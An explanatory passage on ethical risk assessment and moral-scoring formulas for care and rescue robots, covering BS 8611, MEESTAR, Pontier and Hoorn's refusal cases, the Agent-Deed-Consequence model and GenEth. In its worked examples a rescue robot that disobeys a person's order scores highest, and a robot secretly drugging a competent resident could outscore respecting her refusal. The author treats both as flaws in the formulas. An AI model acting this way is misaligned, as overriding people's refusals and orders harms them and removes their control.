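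Nobody has built RoboTed, so the grades are informed guesses. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues repeated the exercise with Purrble, a real plush toy whose racing heartbeat slows when a child strokes it. They found no privacy risks, because the toy has no network connection and stores no data. But they found that losing the toy, which is meant to calm children, could make them more anxious, and that having one could expose a child to bullying by marking them as someone with mental health problems. They doubt that BS 8611 alone would easily have led them to such indirect risks, and credit the assessors' range of expertise, which included psychology. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined the method with a worksheet called an ethics canvas to assess a robot in a radiology department.

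### A hazard table for the medicine round

The grades in the table below are invented for illustration. Likelihood runs from 1 (less than once a year) to 5 (daily), and severity from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (death).

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Design change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps pressing a resident who has refused | 4 | 3 | One repeat offer, then a message to the nurse | Actors refuse 50 times and count the offers |
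| Visitors overhear which medicine a resident takes | 5 | 2 | No drug names unless the resident asks | Listeners try to identify the drug in 50 reminders |
| A resident who has fallen waits while the robot finishes a reminder | 2 | 4 | Every bell also alerts a member of staff at once | Staff ring 50 bells during reminders and time the alerts |
| A resident takes tablets to please the robot | 3 | 3 | No praise and no talk of feelings | After a month, interviewers ask residents why they take their tablets |

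These grades apply before any design change. The team would grade each hazard again afterwards and look for any new hazards the changes had introduced. For example, if the robot doesn't name the drug, Mr Hale will find it harder to notice that it has brought him the wrong tablets.

Safety teams often multiply likelihood by severity and start with the risk that has the highest product. Here the overheard medicine gets 10 and the fallen resident gets 8, so the team would deal with the eavesdropping first. But the grades are ordinal, which means they show order but not the distances between grades. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

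Suppose that visitors overhear a drug name 365 times a year and a fallen resident is left waiting 3 times a year. The eavesdropping does more total harm only if one wait is less than about 122 times as bad as one overheard name (365 divided by 3). Many people would put that ratio far higher, but the multiplication treats a wait as only twice as bad. It also shrinks the ratio of the frequencies from 365 to 3 down to 5 to 2, which is an error in the opposite direction. The product can therefore rank the two hazards correctly only by luck.

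The team could keep the grades separate and require a design change for any hazard with a severity of 4 or 5, however rare. If the home keeps good records, the team could use actual frequencies, though someone would still have to decide how much worse one harm is than another.

### Grading the whole arrangement with MEESTAR

MEESTAR is a German model for evaluating technology that helps older people live independently. Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2013) developed it in *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme*, a study for the federal research ministry. The same robot can receive different grades on two wards because the model evaluates what they call a socio-technical arrangement, which consists of a particular person with particular needs, the people around them, and the technology that meets some of those needs.

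Evaluators, ideally in a workshop, consider seven dimensions: care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation in society, and self-understanding (how people see themselves as they age). They look at each from the perspectives of the individual, the organisation and society, and assign one of four stages.

| Stage | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | No ethical concern |
| II | Ethically sensitive, but people can deal with this in practice |
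| III | Extremely sensitive, so it needs constant attention or should not go ahead |
| IV | Unacceptable on ethical grounds |

The ward robot might be rated stage II for self-determination from Mr Hale's perspective if it accepts refusals. From the organisation's perspective, it might be rated stage III if managers start judging staff by how many tablets residents swallow.

The scale has no positive grades, because Manzeschke and colleagues treat doing little or no harm as the minimum and don't want benefits to cancel out problems. Evaluators also don't compare the arrangement with a hypothetical alternative. A robot that sometimes reveals a drug name might get stage II for privacy even if care workers currently shout the names across the dayroom. Care-centred value-sensitive design would show that improvement, because it compares the practice with and without the robot.

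A MEESTAR grade covers the whole arrangement, whereas a moral score covers one action. If the workshop agrees on stage II for self-determination, the grade stays the same whether the robot reminds Mr Hale again, accepts his refusal or leaves him for Mrs Lind. The robot can't use a moral score to choose between those options unless the score can differ between them. Manzeschke and colleagues also rule out a numerical result, so a programmer can't simply convert the stages into weights. The workshop could still limit the robot's options, for instance by forbidding a third reminder.

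Klein and Schlömer (2017), in *A robotic shower system*, tried MEESTAR on a motorised shower chair and washing arm, with 14 older adults and 9 professional carers. A small group of care-home residents put every dimension at stage II, so the engineers had little idea where to start. In the other groups, each participant placed three sticky dots on the dimensions they considered most important. The older adults gave self-understanding seven dots and justice one, while the carers gave self-understanding none and justice six. Safety received only three of the older adults' 30 dots, yet they treated it as indispensable in discussion.

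The conversation was more informative than the grades or the dots. Carers explained that washing someone lets them spot early pressure sores, which a robot arm might miss. But some participants found the three-hour sessions too tiring and didn't use the names of the dimensions in everyday language. Someone also has to apply the findings to the design. *AWOSE* (Strenge and Schack, 2019) proposes a process for doing this in agile development, where teams build a system in short cycles.

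### What each procedure asks of a team

IEEE 7000 is the most demanding of the three. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that the standard would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, but that they would "definitely use it again". Spiekermann and Winkler report that it uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. However, both helped write the standard, and a longer list of potential harms doesn't necessarily lead to a less harmful robot. Teams must still use their judgement to rank values and choose thresholds. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. A team could complete all five processes and still have no rule for dividing the robot's time between Mr Hale and Mrs Lind.

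BS 8611 requires less reorganisation because a firm can add ethical hazards to its existing risk assessment. Assessors still have to anticipate hazards that the guide doesn't list and decide how much risk reduction is reasonably practicable. A team using MEESTAR needs a detailed description of one arrangement and people willing to discuss it. The participants must decide where stage II ends and stage III begins, which could determine whether the home introduces the robot.

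All three are voluntary as of late 2026. IEEE (2021) lists its standard as active, with no revision under way, and calls the use of its standards "wholly voluntary". BS 8611 is guidance, and firms could not claim compliance with the 2016 edition. MEESTAR is a research tool. A care home could still require any of them in a purchase contract, and lawmakers can refer to IEEE standards in legislation. Data protection and product safety laws apply to the robot regardless, and following IEEE 7000 does not show that a manufacturer has obeyed them.

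## Scoring an action as a weighted sum

A moral score is a number that a robot computes for each possible action to rank them. The most direct way to compute it is to grade the action on several moral considerations, multiply each grade by a weight for how much that consideration counts, and add up the results. Landuyt's navigation software ranked paths along a corridor this way, with politeness and progress among its terms. Two published formulas apply the same arithmetic to openly moral questions. One, from 2012, is used to decide whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, and the other, from 2022, is used to grade a rescue robot's choices in a collapsed building. Their developers worked them out on paper or in simulation and have since added to both.

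### Six patients who refuse treatment

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, gave their program three goals from medical ethics: autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. For each goal, the program holds a belief between −1 and 1 about how far an action serves it. A belief of 1 means that the action serves the goal completely, and −1 means that it works against it completely. To get the moral score, the program multiplies each belief by the goal's weight and adds the products:

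Morality = (autonomy × 1) + (non-maleficence × 0.74) + (beneficence × 0.52)

The order of the weights follows a consensus in medical ethics that the Andersons described. A carer should challenge a patient's decision only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would harm the patient or deprive them of a large benefit. Autonomy therefore gets the highest weight. Non-maleficence comes next because any harm can justify a challenge, whereas a lost benefit has to be large. Pontier and Hoorn don't explain why they set the two lower weights at 0.74 and 0.52.

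They tested the program on six cases from *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the ethicists Buchanan and Brock. In each case a patient refuses treatment, and the carer can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The first patient has an irrational fear of medicines and refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Trying again scores −0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other goals, so its total is −0.5 + 0.74 + 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting scores 0.5, −1 and −1, for a total of −0.76. The program selects trying again, as Buchanan and Brock recommend.

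The table gives the scores for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence, in that order. The totals are calculated from the formula. A few differ by up to 0.04 from the totals Pontier and Hoorn print, but the verdicts are the same.

| Refusal | Scores for trying again | Scores for accepting | Total for trying again | Total for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, from irrational fear | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, −1, −1 | **0.76** | −0.76 |
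| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | −0.5, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.76 | **1.74** (−0.26 before adding 2) |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, on religious grounds | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | **2.37** (0.37 before adding 2) |
| Drug that only eases symptoms, because of a false rumour | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.24 | **0.24** |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because the patient denies having cancer | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | **0.13** | −0.13 |
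| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, probably from depression | −0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, −1 | **0.02** | −0.02 |

The program reaches the same verdict as the ethicists in all six cases, but only with an extra rule that adds 2 to the total of any action with the maximum autonomy score of 1. Pontier and Hoorn included this rule so that the program would never question the decision of a fully autonomous patient. It changes the verdict in only one case, in which a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Without the extra 2, accepting his refusal would score −0.26 and trying again would score 0.76, so the program would keep pressing him.

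### Why better weights would not help

Pontier and Hoorn could not have avoided the extra rule by giving autonomy a higher weight, because the cases of the cancer patient and the religious patient require incompatible weights.

Let *a* be the weight of autonomy and *s* the combined weight of non-maleficence and beneficence. In the cancer case, trying again scores −0.5*a* + 0.5*s* and accepting scores 0.5*a* − 0.5*s*, so trying again scores higher only if *s* is greater than *a*. In the religious case, accepting scores *a* − *s* and trying again scores −0.5*a* + *s*, so accepting scores higher only if *s* is less than 0.75*a*. No positive weights can meet both conditions, so none give the right answer in both cases.

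Changing the scores in the religious case doesn't solve the problem either. One could argue that pressing a fully autonomous man violates his autonomy completely, so trying again should score −1 for autonomy instead of −0.5. Accepting would then score higher if *s* were less than *a*, but the cancer case still requires *s* to be greater than *a*. Every score in the religious case would then be exactly twice the matching score in the cancer case, and doubling all the scores in a weighted sum can't change which total is higher. Buchanan and Brock nevertheless give opposite verdicts in the two cases, because they think a competent adult's fully autonomous refusal settles the matter even when he will probably die.

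The Andersons and Armen had argued in 2006 that linear weights can't capture how moral duties relate to each other. Pontier and Hoorn accept that their religious case supports this. They also suggest that the program would have seemed human enough without the rule, since most lay people might question a refusal that was likely to be fatal. That may be true, but the program was supposed to match the ethicists' judgments.

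### What adding 2 does and doesn't override

An override rule settles a case regardless of the weighted sum. Adding 2 to the score for accepting a refusal achieves this when the only alternative is to try again, but a ward robot has more options. Suppose a competent resident refuses a life-saving drug, and the robot could return later with a leaflet about the risks. If someone scores this option 0.5 for autonomy and 1 for each of the other goals, it gets 1.76. Accepting the refusal gets 1.74, even with the extra 2, so the robot returns with the leaflet. That may be the right choice, but the rule was meant to stop the robot from questioning the decision at all. A designer who wants a true override would have the robot discard every option that challenges a fully autonomous refusal before it computes any totals.

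The rule also lets a tiny change in the robot's belief about autonomy reverse its decision. If that belief drops from 1 to 0.99 in the religious case, the total for accepting falls from 1.74 to −0.27 and the robot starts pressing the patient again. A robot could hardly measure autonomy that precisely. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether anyone is ever fully autonomous. The definition they cite requires the patient to understand the situation and be free from outside pressure, pain and irrational fear, and even the religious patient might be under pressure from a religious leader. The override may never apply if the home uses this definition strictly, but a loose reading will lead the robot to accept refusals from people who are confused.

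Pontier and Hoorn also raise the problem of euthanasia. A fully autonomous request to die would get the same three scores as the religious refusal, so the program would approve it. Yet active euthanasia is illegal in many countries, and most people see a difference between letting someone refuse a drug and giving them a lethal one. The program can't consider this difference because none of its three scores represents it.

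Even where the override plays no part, small changes in the weights or scores can reverse some verdicts. In the case of the facial growth, the two options differ by only 0.04. Trying again scores higher only if beneficence has a weight above 0.5, and Pontier and Hoorn gave it 0.52. At 0.49, the program would accept the patient's refusal of surgery, and he would go on living as an outcast. It would also accept the refusal if an assessor rated the benefit of surgery at 0.95 instead of 1.

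The cancer verdict depends on counting the same months of life twice. Buchanan and Brock describe dying sooner as a harm and losing the chance of a longer life as a lost benefit, so each option gets a score for both. If the assessor counted those months only once, as either a benefit or a harm avoided, the program would accept the refusal. Counting them only as a benefit would give the same scores as in the false rumour case. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about how to count the months, as the Andersons disagree with Beauchamp and Childress about how to classify preventing harm.

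The program's six correct verdicts are weak evidence that it would get a seventh right, because Pontier and Hoorn had three weights to choose, each verdict had only two possible answers, and they needed an extra rule for the case that didn't fit.

Mr Hale's refusal of his diuretic is an easier case. If missing one dose scores −0.2 for both non-maleficence and beneficence, and taking it scores 0.2 for both, then accepting his refusal scores 0.75, even before the robot adds 2, and trying again scores −0.25. The formula is less useful once Mrs Lind rings her bell, because it doesn't include justice. Pontier and Hoorn left justice out because the disputes they wanted to match were about one patient's autonomy and welfare.

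### Splitting autonomy into two factors

Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, describe a later version of the program with justice as a fourth goal, ranked below the others. They also replaced the single score for autonomy with two factors. Negative autonomy is freedom from interference by other people. Positive autonomy is the ability to make a meaningful choice. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies them:

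Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy

Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

Positive autonomy is a product, so it is zero if any of its factors is zero. This fits fairly well, because a patient who knows nothing about what a drug does can't make a meaningful choice about it, however clearly he thinks. Negative autonomy is a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity, because someone who has lost some privacy can still be largely in control of his life.

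The extra detail could help a robot choose what to do next. Suppose a resident refuses a tablet because of a false rumour, and scores 0.2 for information and 1 for both cognitive functioning and reflection. Her positive autonomy is 0.2, and the robot could raise it by telling her the facts. Another resident might have the same positive autonomy because of dementia. Explaining the drug to him would do little good, so the robot should probably call the nurse. The original program would have given both residents the same low score and treated them alike.

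Multiplication also compounds small shortfalls. A resident who scores 0.9 for each of information, cognitive functioning and reflection has a positive autonomy of only 0.73. If the robot's override still required a score of 1, almost nobody would qualify. A designer who combined the two ideas would have to choose a lower threshold.

Pontier and colleagues distinguish positive autonomy from beneficence. People who think harder about their choices often make healthier ones, but a Jehovah's Witness may reflect carefully and still refuse a blood transfusion. Someone entering rehab may give up some freedom for a time to think more clearly later. When Pontier and colleagues applied the two-factor version to cases from Dutch medical courts, its decisions agreed with those of the judges, who had sometimes allowed short-term coercion for the sake of long-term positive autonomy. The same reasoning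 would be dangerous in a care robot, because almost any pressure on a resident can be defended as good for his autonomy in the end.

Pontier and colleagues also added emotion and personality. An action's final score was a weighted sum of its morality, its usefulness to the agent and the emotional state it was expected to produce. In one test, 153 people estimated how likely they were to commit a crime in four scenarios. The researchers tuned the model on half of the participants, and it predicted the other half's answers better than versions with only the moral, rational or emotional part. This is evidence about how people decide to break the law, not a reason to build a care robot that decides the same way. Feelings make people favour those close to them, and a robot that copied this might go first to whichever resident chatted to it most.

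### Character, deed and outcome

Pontier and Hoorn took their goals from medical ethics, whereas the Agent-Deed-Consequence model starts from a theory of how people make quick moral judgements. In this theory, people evaluate the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself and its consequences. These three parts correspond roughly to virtue ethics, duty ethics and consequentialism, so a designer can draw on all three traditions.

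Pflanzer, Dubljević and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, turned the model into a formula:

M = A·W<sub>A</sub> + D·W<sub>D</sub> + C·W<sub>C</sub>

For each proposal, the machine scores the agent (A), the deed (D) and the consequence (C) from 1 to 5. The programmer or user sets the three weights, which must add up to 1. The weighted sum is the proposal's moral value M, which can't exceed 5, and the proposal with the highest M is the best. The formula only evaluates proposals, so something else has to come up with them.

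One example is a rescue robot in a partly collapsed building that may come down completely at any moment. It finds one person who is conscious and trapped by the leg, and another who is unconscious and bleeding from the head. Two more people are lying deeper in the wreckage, but the robot doesn't know this. In the first scenario, it amputates the conscious person's leg without consent and takes both people out. In the second, it gets consent to amputate, suggests searching further, and obeys when the person orders it to take them both out first. In the third, it also gets consent but disobeys the order, finds the other two people and saves all four.

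| | Amputates without consent | Gets consent and obeys | Gets consent and disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Deed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Consequence | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| M at weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | **4.4** |
| M at weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | **4.6** |

The disobedient robot scores highest with both sets of weights. It scores one point lower than the obedient robot for the agent but two points higher for the consequence, so it stays ahead unless W<sub>A</sub> is more than twice W<sub>C</sub>. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, the obedient robot would score 4.4 and the disobedient one 4.2.

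The weight of the deed has no effect on the ranking because all three deeds score 4. The equal scores are surprising because in one case the robot cuts off a conscious person's leg without asking. Pflanzer and colleagues justify that score by saying the robot chose the most efficient way of possibly saving both people. They give the obedient robot 4 instead of 5 because it didn't save anyone else, although its consequence score already reflects this. So a programmer who cared about consent could raise W<sub>D</sub> as far as the formula allows and still get the same ranking.

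The robot's disobedience lowers its character score, but another assessor might call it a bad deed because it exposes two injured people to more danger after one of them told the robot not to. If the disobedient robot got 2 for the deed, its total with the first set of weights would be 3.8, just below the obedient robot's 3.9. The model allows that score, since Pflanzer and colleagues call their scores arbitrary and provide no scale for assigning them.

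A good outcome can also make up for a terrible deed. Suppose a competent resident on the ward refuses a heart drug and the robot, meaning well, hides it in her tea. Drugging her secretly might score 5 for the agent, 1 for the deed and 5 for the consequence, which gives 3.8 at weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Accepting her refusal might score 5 for the agent, 5 for the deed and 1 for the consequence, which gives only 3.4. With these scores, the robot will choose to drug her whenever W<sub>C</sub> is higher than W<sub>D</sub>.

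If the designer raised W<sub>D</sub> above 0.5, the worst possible deed could never beat a perfect one, whatever the other scores. It could still beat a deed that scored 2 or 3, though, and minor faults would count for more. The robot might leave someone on the floor because helping her would mean entering her room without knocking. An override rule that excludes any action with a deed score of 1 handles the poisoned tea more cleanly, and lets the designer set the weights to suit ordinary decisions.

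The building table also depends on hindsight. The disobedient robot gets 5 for the consequence because there turned out to be more survivors and the building stayed up. The robot couldn't have known either when it had to choose. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this and say people could score the consequence afterwards, or the robot could predict it with some acceptable error.

Even a crude prediction can change which action scores higher. Suppose that going on scores 5 for the consequence if it succeeds and 1 if the building collapses, while leaving at once certainly scores 3. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected consequence score of going on is 1 + 4*p*. With the first set of weights, going on has an expected value of 2.8 + 1.6*p* and leaving has a value of 3.9, so going on is better only if *p* is above about 69%. With the second set, the threshold is about 58%. A robot with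 no information about whether anyone else is inside would have trouble justifying a probability above either threshold, and it would need some way of simulating outcomes to make a better estimate.

Researchers are still working out when a robot should disobey. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) builds moral considerations into an agent's cycle of planning and acting, so that they can change what it does partway through a task. It also notes that different moral frameworks may give different answers about when an agent should depart from its instructions. In the building example, too, the answer depends on how much weight obedience gets.

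### How people combine the three parts

One argument for the formula is that it resembles human judgement. Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested this in *Deciphering moral intuition* with short stories that varied the agent, the deed and the consequence independently. In one story, a man who may have syphilis has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife. He either tells her what the doctor suspects or lies about it, and he turns out to be healthy or ill. In a more dramatic story, a passenger on a hijacked plane wants either to protect people or to keep some stolen jewels. He calms the hijacker or cripples him, and everyone on board lives or dies.

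All three parts affected how acceptable people found the man's behaviour, which they rated from 1 to 10, but the size of each effect varied greatly between the stories. In the second of two experiments, with 786 people, telling the truth about the syphilis raised the rating by 4.2 points, a loyal character by 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.2. In the plane story, a good outcome raised it by 2.9 points, a peaceful deed by 1.5 and a good motive by 0.5.

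If a programmer turned these effects into weights that add up to 1, the deed would get about 0.56 in the syphilis story and 0.30 in the plane story, while the consequence would get about 0.16 and 0.60. These weights partly reflect how bad each lie, blow or death seemed, so they don't measure only how much each factor matters. Still, they give no reason to use the same weights for a missed laxative and a fall.

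The parts also affected one another. In the syphilis story, telling the truth improved the rating more if the man had been loyal than if he had been unfaithful. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, because it adds the same amount for an honest deed whoever does it. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a later test of the model, found a stronger interaction. When the deed was bad, neither good intentions nor good consequences appeared to improve people's judgement at all. Dubljevic (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, had expected both to soften the judgement, as they do in the formula. If the workplace finding holds more widely, ordinary people would judge the drug in the tea more harshly than the formula's score suggests.

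The most recent evidence is less favourable to the three-part model. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge everyday driving, such as a parent who either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. Some read a description and others watched a computer-generated video. A good character raised the ratings in both groups. Obeying the traffic rules raised them by 1.7 points among viewers but lowered them by 1.4 among readers. Avoiding a collision affected the readers' ratings but had almost no effect on the viewers' ratings.

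Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal. *Morality on the road*, an earlier study that used the same written scenes with academic philosophers, found that all three parts mattered in the expected direction. The 2026 researchers also showed driving scenes to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. All three parts had the expected effect in that experiment, and character again had by far the largest. Character's effect may have been so large partly because the bad drivers were so obviously bad. One was an abusive parent and another was violent towards a stray dog.

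The same event produced different weights, and even a different sign, depending on how it was presented, which is awkward for a programmer. A team that set the ward robot's weights from a written questionnaire might get a robot that residents dislike when they watch it work. More encouragingly for anyone who wants a shared standard, the ethicists' preferences for virtue ethics, duty ethics or consequentialism made no detectable difference to how they weighed the three parts.

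All of these participants judged human beings, mostly after the outcome was known, and even a perfect description of how people judge would not show that they judge well. It is also unclear what the agent score should measure in a machine. Pflanzer and colleagues gave the obedient robot a high score because it helped people, followed orders and explained the alternatives, but these are all actions rather than character. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could show something like character in how it brakes or gives way at a junction. On the ward, the equivalent might be whether the robot waits for Mr Hale to finish his sentence.

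### From scores to permissions

The latest application of the model is to smart cities, where automated systems control things like traffic lights and gunshot detectors. NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025) reports that Daniel Shussett and Veljko Dubljević have restated the model in deontic logic, a formal language for what someone ought to do or may do. Their example is a traffic system that detects a vehicle with flashing lights. The system should change the signals for an ambulance on an emergency call, because its request for priority is legitimate, but not for a private car whose owner has put lights on the roof to get home faster.

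This suits some moral questions better than a weighted sum does. The driver of the private car shouldn't get a green light just because he would benefit from it enormously. But the system still has to tell the two vehicles apart, and someone has to decide which requests are legitimate. Shussett describes simulations across several technologies as the next step, with trials in real settings only if the model behaves consistently. The work so far shows that people can write the model in logic, but not whether it would run a city well.

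### Choices for the designer

Different parties can set the scores and the weights. Pflanzer and colleagues would let the machine assign the scores and the programmer or user choose the weights. On the ward, "the user" could mean Mr Hale, the nurse or the manager who bought the robot. Mr Hale has a good claim to decide how much his own health counts against his wishes, but not how much Mrs Lind's fall counts against his tablet. The home could therefore let residents adjust the weights that concern only themselves, and have a group of residents and staff agree on the rest.

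Whoever sets the weights needs to know what the scores mean. If a consequence of 1 means death in one case and a missed laxative in another, the same weight will have very different effects. A written scale with examples from the ward would help, such as defining 2 as "needs a doctor within a day". The team could then have two nurses score the same 20 refusals separately. If their scores often differed by more than a point, adjusting the second decimal place of a weight would be pointless.

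The designer also has to decide which considerations the robot may trade against each other. Minutes of waiting and small inconveniences seem suitable for a sum, since most people accept a little more of one for a little less of the other. Secretly drugging a competent resident doesn't seem suitable, and an override should forbid it. Each override needs a condition the robot can check reliably. "Fully autonomous" is a poor condition if the robot has to estimate it from a conversation. A nurse's record that the resident can decide about this medicine is much better, although it may be out of date if the resident has a fever that morning.

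Finally, the team should test how easily the verdicts change, for example by raising and lowering every weight by 10% and recomputing the totals. In Pontier and Hoorn's six cases, with the override in place, this can change only the verdict on the facial growth. The cancer verdict holds by 0.03 in the worst combination, but a 20% change would overturn it. For the collapsed building, Pflanzer and colleagues compared two sets of weights, but both gave the consequence more weight than the agent, so they were unlikely to produce different verdicts on the disobedient robot. The obedient robot scores highest in a third of all possible ways of dividing the weights.

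The team should also vary the scores, which are often less certain than the weights. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) presents a more formal way to check risk-based ethical decision models, using fuzzy methods that let something belong to a category to a degree. This may suit a judgement like "severe harm" better than a sharp cut-off. Instead of choosing weights by hand, the team could also learn decision rules from cases that ethicists have already judged.

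When the check shows that a verdict could easily be reversed, the robot could message the nurse instead of acting on a difference of 0.04. The home would have to set the margin within which the robot does this. If the margin were wide, the nurse would get a message about nearly every refusal on the nine o'clock round. Narrowing it would leave the robot to settle cases on which two nurses might disagree.

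## Deriving decision rules from ethicists' verdicts on cases

Many people can say which of two actions is right without being able to say how much autonomy should count against harm. GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, derives a decision rule that agrees with all the verdicts ethicists enter on particular cases, so nobody has to choose the weights for a weighted sum. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, used it for medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They expect ethicists to agree about most of what such machines will have to do, and they want machines to stay out of decisions on which ethicists disagree.

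### How GenEth represents a choice

A feature is anything morally relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number measures the degree to which it is present (positive) or absent (negative). Each feature comes with a duty to minimise or maximise it, and another whole number measures the degree to which the action satisfies or violates that duty. An action that involves one degree of harm therefore scores −1 for the duty to minimise harm. GenEth represents an action only as a list of its duty scores.

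A case compares two actions. For each duty, the program subtracts the worse action's score from the better action's score to get a duty differential. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the example of a patient who refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it. Notifying the overseer, the person in charge of the robot, scores 1 for minimising harm and −1 for respecting autonomy. Keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. If notifying is the better action, the duty differentials are (2, −2).

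A principle consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum differential for every duty. Action *a* counts as preferable to action *b* if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause:

p(*a*, *b*) is true if
(Δd<sub>1</sub> ≥ v<sub>1,1</sub> and … and Δd<sub>n</sub> ≥ v<sub>n,1</sub>) or … or (Δd<sub>1</sub> ≥ v<sub>1,m</sub> and … and Δd<sub>n</sub> ≥ v<sub>n,m</sub>)

Here Δd<sub>i</sub> is how much more *a* satisfies duty *i* than *b* does, and v<sub>i,j</sub> is the minimum Δd<sub>i</sub> that clause *j* requires. A negative minimum means *a* may do somewhat worse than *b* on that duty.

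### Learning from two driving cases

The 2014 paper demonstrates the learning procedure with a car that can take control from its driver. The first two cases involve the duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, in that order.

In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist says to leave the driver alone, so GenEth subtracts the first set of scores from the second to get (0, 0, 2). It also reverses the signs to get (0, 0, −2), which the principle must exclude.

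Scores run from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2. The program starts with the single clause (−2, −2, −2), which every comparison satisfies, and raises the minimums until the clause no longer covers the rejected verdict. Raising the third minimum to −1 is enough, which gives (−2, −2, −1).

In Case 2, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says to take control. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first represents the case as (0, 2, −2), and its reverse is (0, −2, 2). The clause from Case 1 covers this reverse, so GenEth also raises that clause's minimum for staying in lane. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), excludes both wrong verdicts but doesn't cover the right verdict in Case 2. GenEth therefore adds a second clause, starting from (−2, −2, −2), and raises its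 minimum for staying in lane to 1.

| Differentials | Ethicist's verdict | Meets (−2, −1, −1)? | Meets (−2, 1, −2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (0, 0, 2) | Right | Yes | No |
| Case 1 reversed: (0, 0, −2) | Wrong | No | No |
| Case 2: (0, 2, −2) | Right | No | Yes |
| Case 2 reversed: (0, −2, 2) | Wrong | No | No |

Under this rule, the car should prefer an action that is at least one degree better at staying in lane, or one that is no more than one degree worse at both staying in lane and respecting autonomy. GenEth found the rule through inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for logical rules that fit every example. Given four more cases and two more duties (keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people), GenEth produced five clauses.

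A weighted sum could have reproduced the ethicist's verdicts in all six driving cases, with weights of 2 for staying in lane and for preventing harm, and 1 for everything else. Clauses are more useful for Pontier and Hoorn's six refusals of treatment, which no set of positive weights could fit. Four clauses reproduce all six verdicts without an override rule, although using that many clauses for six cases makes the fit very flexible. Under one clause, an action is preferred if it is at least 1.5 better for autonomy, which protects the two religious patients but not the cancer patient.

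### What happens when two verdicts conflict

The ethicist doesn't have to list the features in advance. In an earlier paper also called *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson (2013) started with no features and entered cases in which a patient refuses medicine and the robot must decide whether to notify the overseer.

In the first case, the patient will come to harm without the drug, so the robot should notify. This introduced harm as a feature. In the second, the drug would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the robot should not notify. The ethicist named benefit as the relevant feature, but notifying scored higher on benefit, so no duty favoured the right action. The program prompted the ethicist for the missing feature, and the ethicist named respect for autonomy, then added autonomy scores to the first case.

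In the third case, the drug would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the robot should notify. This case had the same scores as the second but the opposite verdict. An action can't be right in one case and wrong in another if the two are alike in every relevant respect, so the ethicist had to change a verdict, name another feature or use finer degrees. The ethicist chose finer degrees and scored a considerable benefit as 2 instead of 1.

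The resulting principle has three clauses. Under the first, an action is preferable if it is at least one degree better at minimising harm. Under the second, it is preferable if it is at least three degrees better on benefit. Under the third, it is acceptable if it is no more than one degree worse on harm, three worse on benefit and one worse on autonomy. The benefit threshold of 3 separates a small benefit, which produces a differential of 2, from a considerable one, which produces 4.

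On the ward, ethicists might say that the robot should accept Mr Hale's refusal of his diuretic today but tell the nurse if he refuses for a third day running. GenEth would require them to state what had changed, perhaps that fluid was building up in his lungs. This is an advantage over adjusting a weight until the answer looks right. However, an ethicist who had made a mistake could invent a feature to justify it, and the program could not distinguish that feature from a genuine one.

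### Ranking a care robot's actions

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) used a learned principle to control Nao, a small humanoid care robot, both in simulation and with a real machine. Nao can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage someone who has been still for too long, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for another task.

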